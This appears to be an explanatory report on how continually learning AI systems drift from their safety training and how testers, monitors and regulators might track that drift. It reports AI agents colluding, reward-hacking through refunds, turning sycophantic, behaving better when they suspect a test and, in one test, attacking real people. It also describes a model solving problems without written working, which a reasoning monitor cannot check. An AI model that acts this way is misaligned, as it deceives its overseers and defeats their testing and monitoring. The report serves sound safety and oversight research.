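One model, trained by reinforcement learning to use the tool, used it on 57.3% of hard problems when it started with no history, but on only 17.2% after five easy problems. Its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. GPT-4.1 mini changed less. Its tool use fell from 58.6% to 47.1%, and its accuracy fell from 32.5% to 25.5%.

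"Tipping" is a misleading name for this result. The trained model's use of the tool fell in every round, with the biggest drop after a single easy problem, so it didn't suddenly cross a threshold. The test also had no control in which the agent saw the same easy problems without the rewards, so it can't show whether the agent learned from the rewards or copied its recent answers, as the agents in the investment test may have done. The test also measured a habit of using a tool, which is very different from a safety rule.

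In another experiment, closer to what the name suggests, eight agents each decided whether to collude, after some had been trained against it. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's money grew by 20%; otherwise, each colluder lost 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore makes money on average if the chance of success is above one half, and seeing others succeed can raise an agent's estimate of that chance above one half.

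When four colluders were enough to succeed, training had cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to as little as 35.7%, but collusion then grew over three rounds as agents saw it work. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. Experience could therefore weaken or strengthen the trained behaviour.

Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer limited protection, but one of their results is more encouraging. In a bargaining game, a model trained to keep to its assigned side did so steadily for six rounds, while the untrained version and GPT-4.1 mini increasingly broke their roles.

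### Changes to weights, tools and workflows

The evidence on drift in weights comes from models that generate their own practice problems and train on their answers. Shao and colleagues tested several such models, mostly with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and all became less safe. In two runs of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden collapse seen in the customer-service agent. A separate computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

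The practice problems contained nothing openly harmful, so these results fit the idea that new training can overwrite safety training. But the study had no matching copies trained on other material, so it can't show that self-generated problems are worse than any other kind. None of these models learned from real users. Extra safety training repaired little of the damage. For one model, it raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

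In the workflow experiment, a program searched for the best way to organise an agent's steps on programming problems. The workflow it selected asked the model, Qwen2.5-72B, for three solutions and picked one. The system then refused 5.6% of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3%, and produced harmful code for 83.1%, up from 54.4%.

The model itself need not have become more willing to help. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the system always preferred a solution to a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts did:

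$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

This gives 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, since three attempts at the same request are not fully independent. But the calculation shows how a system can become much less safe while its model stays the same.

The results for tools are harder to interpret. Agents running on eight models wrote a tool for one task and then reused it in a second task where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 76%. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that wrote a new tool each time, so it shows that agents often write or use tools insecurely, but not that keeping the tools made the agents less safe.

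### A test on 2026 models

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, with newer models (GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5). The agents act as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to emails, medical records and bank details. An agent first does several ordinary tasks and, depending on the test, may rewrite its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then stop it from changing further and give it tasks with a safety risk. A paired agent that has never been able to change itself attempts the same tasks.

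In one example, an agent changes its instructions in response to feedback on a task. The change helps with that task but later causes the agent to disclose access details that the recipient doesn't need.

With every model and every kind of change, the researchers found cases in which the changed agent failed a safety test that its fixed partner passed. The changed agents also completed more tasks in all but one comparison. These results can't show how common such failures are, because an automated search rewrote the tasks to look for these cases. Agents can also act differently when they repeat the same task, so a single failure by a changed agent is weak evidence that learning caused it. To reduce this problem, the researchers had a language model judge whether each failure could be traced to an earlier change.

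### Do stored profiles make models more sycophantic?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should correct them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied it using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers used a language model to condense each student's conversations into a memory profile.

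They then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done anything wrong. Compared with no context, profiles raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 mini. They made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

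The full conversations affected the first three models much less than the profile did, by 12, 2 and 4 points. The profile contained less information than the conversations behind it, but it came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found a smaller average effect in a larger test. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message was designed to invite agreement, but they counted agreement as a failure only if the user's claim called for correction or caution. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised the failure rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4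 for GPT-4o mini.

Extra text alone did not cause the effect, because in the two controls a different user's profile made little difference and a long conversation about science and coding reduced failures by 1.5 points. The effect of the right profile shrank to 3.9 points when that conversation came between the profile and the message. However, the researchers had written each message for a particular invented user, so a matching profile may simply have made the user's claim more convincing.

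Both studies compared models' answers with and without a finished user profile in the prompt. Neither tested a commercial memory feature or measured whether sycophancy keeps growing as a profile gets longer. They support the narrower conclusion that information stored about a user can make some models less willing to disagree with that user.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of unwanted change in a released model also involved sycophancy. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen the problem in user feedback and its own monitoring, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,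 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness and safety. This update added a signal based on whether ChatGPT users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had said more simply that it relied too much on short-term feedback.

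The role of memory is less clear. The same update changed how the model used memory. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general. The later studies of user profiles make it more plausible that memory contributed, but they don't show how much it did in this case.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, in three public collections of human choices between AI answers, people more often preferred the more agreeable answer, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreeing was right. Both findings complicate the idea that people simply prefer flattery. None of the collections contains ChatGPT's thumbs-up data, which may differ.

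A small preference can still grow in training. In another experiment, the same researchers trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness, and trained matching copies with a judge that rewarded the opposite. The first group's rate of inappropriate agreement was 0.3 points higher after ten training steps and 3 points higher after 1,000. The researchers chose these qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Qualities picked at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

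OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy because none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That user trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users were pleased. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it.

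### How a "Nerdy" personality spread goblins

A later case had a clearer cause. In November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. While training the model to adopt it, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about goblins and other creatures.

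Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. This means that goblins came up about 78 times as often per response as they did elsewhere:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

For the same problems, OpenAI compared answers that used the word "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that used neither. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these words higher.

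The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions rose in training under the Nerdy instructions, they rose by almost the same proportion without them. OpenAI also used some of the model's answers as examples for later training, so an answer that mentioned goblins could teach the next version to mention them too. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and the training examples contained many goblins and gremlins.

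OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, then removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, it also added an instruction to its coding product to suppress them.

The GPT-4o and goblin incidents both came from developer updates. OpenAI chose the rewards, did the training away from users and decided when to release the models, so neither incident involved a system teaching itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues nevertheless cite the goblins as an example of how changing one disposition can affect another. Automatic learning from users could go wrong in the same ways, with less time for anyone to notice. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o, and Cursor's five-hour cycle would allow about 14 updates in that time.

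### Which kinds of drift have researchers observed?

The findings fall into four groups, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Kind of change | Observed? | Where | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of an assigned goal | Yes | Simulations with goals set by a prompt | Newer models resisted direct pressure, but many drifted after reading a weaker agent's record |
| Weaker refusals | Yes | Tests of agents with saved experience, self-training or new workflows | Part of the change reflects greater capability, and nobody has measured it in ordinary use |
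| Flattery | Yes | Tests with user profiles, and the GPT-4o update | The effect of profiles ranges from almost none to very large, depending on the model |
| A lasting new aim | No | – | Few studies have looked for one |

A system with a lasting new aim would pursue an outcome that nobody had assigned, across unrelated tasks and sessions, even for less reward. The customer-service agent that gave away refunds does not qualify, because it was following a mistaken rule for getting good ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit after its instructions changed, but researchers had given it that goal. Das, Tay and colleagues also had to supply the harmful goal in their memory experiment. ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins through several versions, but this was only a habit of speech.

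These studies are weak evidence that such aims won't appear, since most measured refusals, agreement or success at an assigned task. Longer records might not be enough to reveal them either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that a test can log every change an agent makes to itself and still miss drift, because the agent's standard for which changes to keep may also have shifted.

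## Can testing keep track of a system that keeps changing?

Testers can usually detect a large change in a system that everyone shares if they keep comparing it with the version they first approved. Detecting small changes takes thousands of prompts, so testing a million personal copies one by one is impractical. Some researchers instead want to forecast how a system will change, but their method is largely untried. Recent models also often identify a situation as a possible test, which makes a good result less reassuring.

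### Why test results expire

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez says an evaluation of a learning system has a "half-life". Each conversation CodeBot learns from may make its evaluation report slightly less accurate, and no single update marks the point where the report stops being true.

"Half-life" suggests a steady decline, which may be too optimistic. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied behaved safely until one unreasonable refund earned it a high rating, so an expiry date based on time alone could easily have come too late.

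Barez also points out a drawback of testing more often, which is that a system that keeps learning during a test learns from the test too. Suppose testers send CodeBot requests for malware every week and mark each refusal as correct. CodeBot might learn to refuse requests worded like the testers' while still helping users who word the same request differently. It might also learn that formal, systematic questions tend to come from testers, and be more careful with them.

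Testers can avoid the direct form of this problem by testing a copy of CodeBot and then deleting it, so that nothing the copy learned reaches users. But a developer who keeps adjusting CodeBot's training until it passes is still indirectly teaching it to pass the test.

### Rehearsing the learning before release

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the ideal, testing after every update, infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user. A rough calculation supports them. A copy of CodeBot with 100 billion parameters that trains on 100,000 tokens a day uses about 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP in a week of learning. Generating 3,800 test answers of a thousand tokens each, enough to detect a one-point rise in harmful compliance, uses about 7.6 × 10^17 FLOP, so checking this one disposition would take more computation than the week of learning.

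Pacchiardi and colleagues propose simulating a system's learning before its release. Testers would put many copies of the system through long simulated use in what they call a trajectory elicitation sandbox. For CodeBot, this might mean 500 copies that each do a simulated year of programming.

Testers have several ways to decide what each copy experiences. They can write the requests in advance, including sequences designed to corrupt the system. They can have simulated programmers respond to whatever CodeBot produces, which is closer to real use because CodeBot's answers affect what it is asked next. Or they can let CodeBot choose its own next task. The copies also get feedback from fixed rules, simulated users or their own reflection, and they learn from it as they would after release.

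At regular intervals, the testers pause the learning, measure each copy's capabilities and dispositions, and switch the learning back on. The measurements show how each copy changes over time. With 500 copies, the testers can begin to estimate how often ordinary use leads to an unsafe system and how much effort an attacker would need to produce one.

Zhao and colleagues did a simpler version of this when they tested household agents after every 20 steps of learning. When they continued some runs past 800 steps, safety was still declining, so a short rehearsal could underestimate the eventual damage.

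When a system chooses its own tasks, its choices can hide a weakness. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), which discusses robots that keep learning after release, warns that a fixed benchmark may give a misleadingly high score to a robot that avoids situations where it is likely to fail. A record of which tasks the robot attempted would show this avoidance.

### Forecasting where a copy is heading

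The sandbox runs also provide training data for monitors that would watch the system after release. Each run yields many examples, each containing a state of the system, the experiences that followed, and the behaviour testers measured afterwards. A monitor learns to predict the behaviour from the state and the experiences.

For instance, the monitor might find that one customer's copy of CodeBot has begun to refuse slightly less often and that most of its users are security researchers. It might then forecast a 20% chance that the copy's rate of harmful compliance will pass 5% within a month. Pacchiardi and colleagues want such forecasts to be calibrated, so about one in five of the monitor's 20% forecasts should come true. The monitor should also warn the developer when a copy is becoming hard to predict, since that may be a sign of an attack.

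This would let the developer reserve full testing for the copies most likely to have changed. The closest existing example that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite is a much more modest statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues, which predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates within its context window. Nobody has yet shown that a monitor can forecast months of change in a commercial product.

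### When small differences grow

Forecasting an AI system's behavior works only if similar copies with similar experiences behave similarly. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning systems may violate this assumption, as the weather does. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere well, but errors too small to measure grow until long-range forecasts are useless.

Suppose two copies of CodeBot have the same two notes in memory, one about asking before making large changes and one about proceeding without asking. The system loads only the note that best matches the task. The cautious note is a slightly better match in the first copy, but a slightly worse one in the second because one programmer phrased a request differently. The first copy asks permission, while the second finishes quickly. Users thank both copies, and the first saves another cautious note while the second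 saves another note about speed. After a month, the two may behave very differently.

If the gap between two such copies grows at a constant rate, its size after $n$ sessions is

$$\delta_n = \delta_0 e^{\lambda n}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the initial gap and $\lambda$, known as a Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast it grows. Suppose the gap doubles every session. A difference of 0.1% then reaches 10% in about seven sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely gains the forecaster only three or four more sessions.

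Testers can demonstrate this kind of sensitivity with a single pair of runs that start out alike and then diverge. Ruling it out is harder, because the system may never have reached the states where it occurs during sandbox testing.

### When there is more than one place to end up

A system may also settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, called attractors, depending on its starting conditions. If all the sandbox runs start in similar conditions, they may all settle into the same harmless pattern, and testers would learn nothing about the others.

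A simple model of CodeBot's memory shows how this could happen. Suppose every note recommends either caution or speed. For each job, CodeBot loads three notes at random, follows the majority, and saves a new note recommending whatever it did. If the new notes replace the whole store each round, and $x_n$ is the share of cautious notes after $n$ rounds, then on average

$$x_{n+1} = 3x_n^2 - 2x_n^3$$

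which is the chance that at least two of the three notes recommend caution. A store that begins with 60% cautious notes is more than 99% cautious after six rounds. One that begins with 40% is less than 1% cautious after the same six rounds. Testers who started every run at 60% would conclude that CodeBot always becomes careful.

Running more simulations helps only up to a point. If 300 runs all end well, testers can be 95% confident that the true share of bad outcomes is below about 1%, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 5%. With a million customers, 1% is 10,000 bad copies. The bound also assumes the simulated customers resemble the real ones, and an attacker would look for the unusual experiences the testers left out.

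### Building systems that are easier to predict

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how common either obstacle is in practice. They recommend starting sandbox tests on today's systems to find out, and suggest four ways developers could make future systems more predictable.

One is a *contractive* update rule, which makes two copies more alike whenever they have the same experience. If each update shrinks the gap between them by 10%, the gap halves in about seven updates, so small differences fade. But the effect of any old lesson shrinks in the same way. After 50 updates, less than 1% would remain, and CodeBot would forget how the team writes its dates unless somebody kept reminding it.

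Developers can also choose what a system seeks out when it explores on its own. A system that looks for novelty reaches more of its possible states, which helps testers find them, but it is more sensitive to small differences. One that tries to avoid surprises is steadier, but may settle into a pattern that is hard to escape.

*Gated adaptation* stops a system from accumulating more experience than the forecasts can reliably cover. If CodeBot's monitor were reliable only 30 days ahead, CodeBot might stop learning after 30 days until someone tested it again. A *circuit breaker* would pause the learning, or restore an earlier state, whenever the monitor's forecasts became too uncertain. Both are easy to picture in a product like Cursor's Composer, where the developer already controls each update. They would be much harder to enforce on a model that someone runs on their own computer.

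These measures are voluntary, and most reduce the adaptability that makes continual learning attractive, so a developer with impatient customers may not adopt them.

### Is all this necessary?

Developers already use filters to block harmful outputs and monitors to check a model's written reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep both. But developers tune these tools on the version they release, so as the system changes after release, a monitor might miss a new kind of failure or raise false alarms about requests the system has learned to handle properly.

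Testers already fine-tune models and attack them to see what they might do, and Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that their proposal has a similar aim. But they argue that current tests don't use what a particular copy has experienced since release, which is the information a forecast needs. They also reject the older approach of running every test after every learning step, which suits a program that learns a few well-defined tasks but not one that does almost anything for millions of people.

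One objection is that users can build so many different agents around one model that nobody could test them all before release, even if none of the agents learned. This seems right, and it supports more testing after release, which the proposal includes.

A harder objection is that it may be impossible to build a general-purpose learning system that avoids both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true and say only experiments can settle it. If so, sandbox tests would still be worth running because they could reveal some dangers, but finding none would be weak evidence of safety.

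### Measuring how far a model has moved

All of these methods need a way to measure change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) compares several for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Its aim is to determine when a modified model behaves differently enough to count as a new one. Testers can compare the two versions' behaviour directly or estimate the difference from how much the developer did to the model.

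The direct method they prefer gives each version a score in several broad areas of capability and adds up the differences:

$$d(C_o, C_a) = \sum_i |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

Here $C_o$ is the original model's list of scores and $C_a$ is the altered model's. If one update raises CodeBot's score in one area by 0.5, and the next raises its score in another area by 0.5, the distance from the original is 1.0. Recording only the largest single difference would give 0.5 and miss half the change. Adding the differences therefore suits a model that changes in many small steps, as long as later steps don't undo earlier ones.

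But a profile of capabilities alone can't show a change in disposition. If CodeBot became more willing to write malware without becoming better at it, the distance would be zero. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues suggest adding dispositions to the profile but leave the details to future work.

Testers can also compare the two versions' answers to individual questions. The study describes a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

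$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two versions agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. Suppose both versions of CodeBot answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would agree on the correct answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and on the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 65.3%. If the two versions agree on 90% of the questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.71, well below the maximum of 1. Comparing only their scores might have shown no change, because both versions are equally accurate.

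This measure is sensitive to narrow changes, and testers can focus it on one subject by choosing the questions, though the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. Models also answer somewhat randomly, so testers would need to run the original version more than once on the same questions to find out how much disagreement is normal.

The less demanding approach uses proxies, such as the computation, data or money that went into the modification. The Commission's one-third rule for downstream modifiers is one such proxy. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues propose testing proxies by modifying several models by different amounts and measuring how much each one's behaviour changes. A proxy that worked for one training method might fail for another. Removing a skill from a model is also much easier than adding one, so the same amount of training can have very different effects.

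They knew of no way for a developer to calculate before release how much a model might change in later training, and they doubted that one would arrive soon.

The study covers changes to the model itself, whereas it treats a chatbot's memory as a change in what the model reads. To detect the effects of memory, testers therefore have to test the whole system with its stored notes in place.

### How many prompts does a comparison need?

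Suppose CodeBot complied with 2% of harmful requests when testers approved it, and they want to know if the rate has risen to 3%. They send the same number of requests to each version. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a rise of this size. The number of requests per version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

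where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen levels of risk and power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.03, this gives about 3,800.

Testers may need fewer requests if they send exactly the same ones to both versions. In the best case, the new version complies with every request the old one did, plus a few more. With 800 requests, a rise of one percentage point in the compliance rate would then produce about eight new failures, and six would be enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Real models are less consistent, so testers would normally need more requests.

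Now suppose the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points every week. The table shows how many requests testers would need to detect the total rise since approval.

| Weeks since approval | Rate of harmful compliance | Requests needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 315,000 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 3,800 |
| 30 | 5.0% | 590 |
| 52 | 7.2% | 250 |

By the end of the year, CodeBot would comply with harmful requests more than three times as often as at the start. A developer who sends 3,800 requests a week and compares each version only with the last one would almost certainly miss this rise. About three of the year's 52 comparisons would look statistically significant, roughly as many as if nothing had changed. Using the same data to compare each version with the approved one would probably reveal the rise within a few months.

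Developers still need to compare each version with the previous one, which helps them find the update that caused a sudden change. Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. Developers could keep the risk of any false alarm in a year of weekly tests below 5% by applying a stricter standard to each test, but this would raise the number of requests from 3,800 to about 8,400.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* proposes a similar comparison, in which testers ask an agent the same set of safety questions over time and measure how much its decisions have changed. The survey notes that this doesn't show whether a change is for the better. It also recommends recording which version of the evaluator produced each score. If a developer replaces the AI model that judges CodeBot's answers, the scores may change even though CodeBot hasn't.

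### When a model suspects a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves in tests as it does with users. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found reason to doubt this. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation.

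A model can suspect a test and still behave normally, so the 96% figure doesn't show how much the suspicion affects its behavior. Anthropic's own tests come closer to measuring this. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of simulated conversations, and an AI judge scored how much awareness of a test had shaped a choice. The score was high enough to link the awareness to something the model did in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

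A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison, and calls the results very tentative.

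If a system that keeps learning gets better at detecting tests, testing could miss its drift completely. Suppose CodeBot complies with 3% of harmful requests when it detects no test and 1% when it detects one. If it detects 40% of tests, testers measure a compliance rate of 2.2%. A year later, it has learned to detect 96% of them, and its compliance rate with ordinary users has doubled to 6%. The testers now measure 1.2% (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 6%) and conclude that CodeBot has become safer.

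The simulated programmers in a sandbox could make the problem worse if CodeBot learned to tell them from real ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a system might explore differently once it recognises a test.

When a model thinks it is being tested, good behaviour loses much more of its value as evidence than bad behaviour does. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real.

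Developers could rely more on monitoring real use, where there is no test to recognise, but this is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. For example, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't check work done this way.

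### Could testers check the inside of the model instead?

Barez hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can partly replace behavioural tests. He compares current evaluations to a driving test for a car that keeps modifying its own engine. An inspector could check that the brakes are still connected instead of repeating the test. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that make CodeBot refuse harmful requests, a program could check them after every update.

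Barez gives several reasons to expect that checking a model's internal features would work better than sending more prompts. A program can check every feature on a short list, whereas nobody can try every possible request. The checks might take little enough compute to run on every update. They might also give an early warning, because a mechanism could weaken considerably before the model began to fail tests. But he says the necessary tools don't exist yet. Current methods describe a model at one moment, and researchers would need new ones to follow a feature through a million updates.

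Some results since his essay support the argument about cost. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that it found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. It built probes, small programs that read such signals, to detect the behaviour efficiently as it happens.

Anthropic has also made progress in translating a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When they used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it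 was being tested but didn't say so. The method could therefore help detect hidden test awareness, though the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand.

Anthropic's latest assessment is more cautious than Barez's hope. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how models work. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. The team wants "white-box" monitors, which read a model's internal activity, because it expects monitors that read only the model's words to become less effective. Its white-box monitors can catch some problems that the others miss, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already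 moved away from full reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The change of direction counts against the most ambitious version of Barez's idea, in which inspectors know every mechanism that matters. It matters less for the narrower version, because a program can monitor a useful signal without anyone understanding the whole model. But Anthropic is cautious about its monitors even for ordinary models. Models whose weights keep changing are harder to monitor, because a probe trained on last month's weights may give wrong readings on this month's.

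Even a perfect check of the refusal mechanism could miss refusal erosion. Training on user satisfaction might leave the mechanism intact and change only how readily CodeBot uses it. A note in memory can also make CodeBot more compliant without changing its weights, so inspecting the weights would find nothing wrong. Monitors that read internal activity during use have a better chance of detecting the note's effect, because it appears in that activity. And since the weights are fixed, a probe doesn't go out of date as it can when training changes them.

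For now, internal checks look most useful for deciding when to run a full test. Suppose CodeBot's developer releases about 1,750 updates a year, close to Cursor's pace, and one in a hundred does real damage. A check that catches 80% of the damaging updates and wrongly flags 5% of the others would raise about 100 alarms, around 14 of them for damaging updates, and would miss three or four. The developer would run 100 full tests instead of 1,750, but would still need to compare CodeBot regularly with the approved version to find damage the check missed.

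## How do regulators already treat products that keep learning?

Medical-device law in the United States and the EU's rules for high-risk AI both let an approved product change without new approval if its maker planned the change and the original approval covered it. American manufacturers seem to have used this only for occasional, tested updates, and the EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet. Both regimes depend on the product having a defined purpose, which a general-purpose agent lacks, but parts of their method would still work for such an agent.

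### Change plans for American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A manufacturer must normally apply again to make a significant change. This suits a hip implant better than software that could improve every month, so in 2019 the FDA proposed "predetermined change control plans" (change plans). Once the FDA approves a change plan, the manufacturer may make the changes it describes without a new approval.

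Congress put the idea into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change consistent with its approved plan. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't sell a poor device on the promise that it will learn.

The statute also limits drift from one product to the next. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. The manufacturer must compare the new device with the version of the existing device that the FDA originally authorised, not a version later changed under a plan.

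The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the August 2025 edition keeps them. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when heart rhythm, blood pressure and other signals show that a patient is becoming unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

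The description of modifications lists this change and the performance it must achieve. Here, false alarms must fall significantly, while sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the software detects) must stay within a set margin of the original device's. It also covers how often the device will be updated, whether people or software will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same updates.

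The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test the change. The manufacturer keeps its test data separate from its training data and sets the pass mark in advance. It compares each new version with the original device and the previous version, whereas California lets large AI developers choose their own baseline. If an update fails for a reason connected with the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update.

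In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. This quickly becomes difficult because each optional change doubles the number of possible versions of the device. Three changes allow eight versions, including the original, and 20 allow more than a million. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes so that it can review them efficiently.

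The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an approved plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law. The FDA can seize such products or seek a court order against the company.

### What falls outside a plan?

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA's examples show how narrow this can be.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
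|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with similar sensitivity | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more phones with suitable cameras | A version for patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for patients with a particular condition | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

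The intensive-care example is the most relevant to general-purpose AI. The manufacturer retrains the software as planned, then notices that the software can now predict instability. Nobody intended this, and the plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer must apply again before it can advertise the new ability.

In that example, the manufacturer notices the ability and wants to advertise it. A company that neither noticed the ability nor wanted to advertise it might release the same software as a routine update. Unplanned abilities are likely to be a bigger problem with a language model, because it uses the same weights for many jobs.

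### An update to Fibresolve

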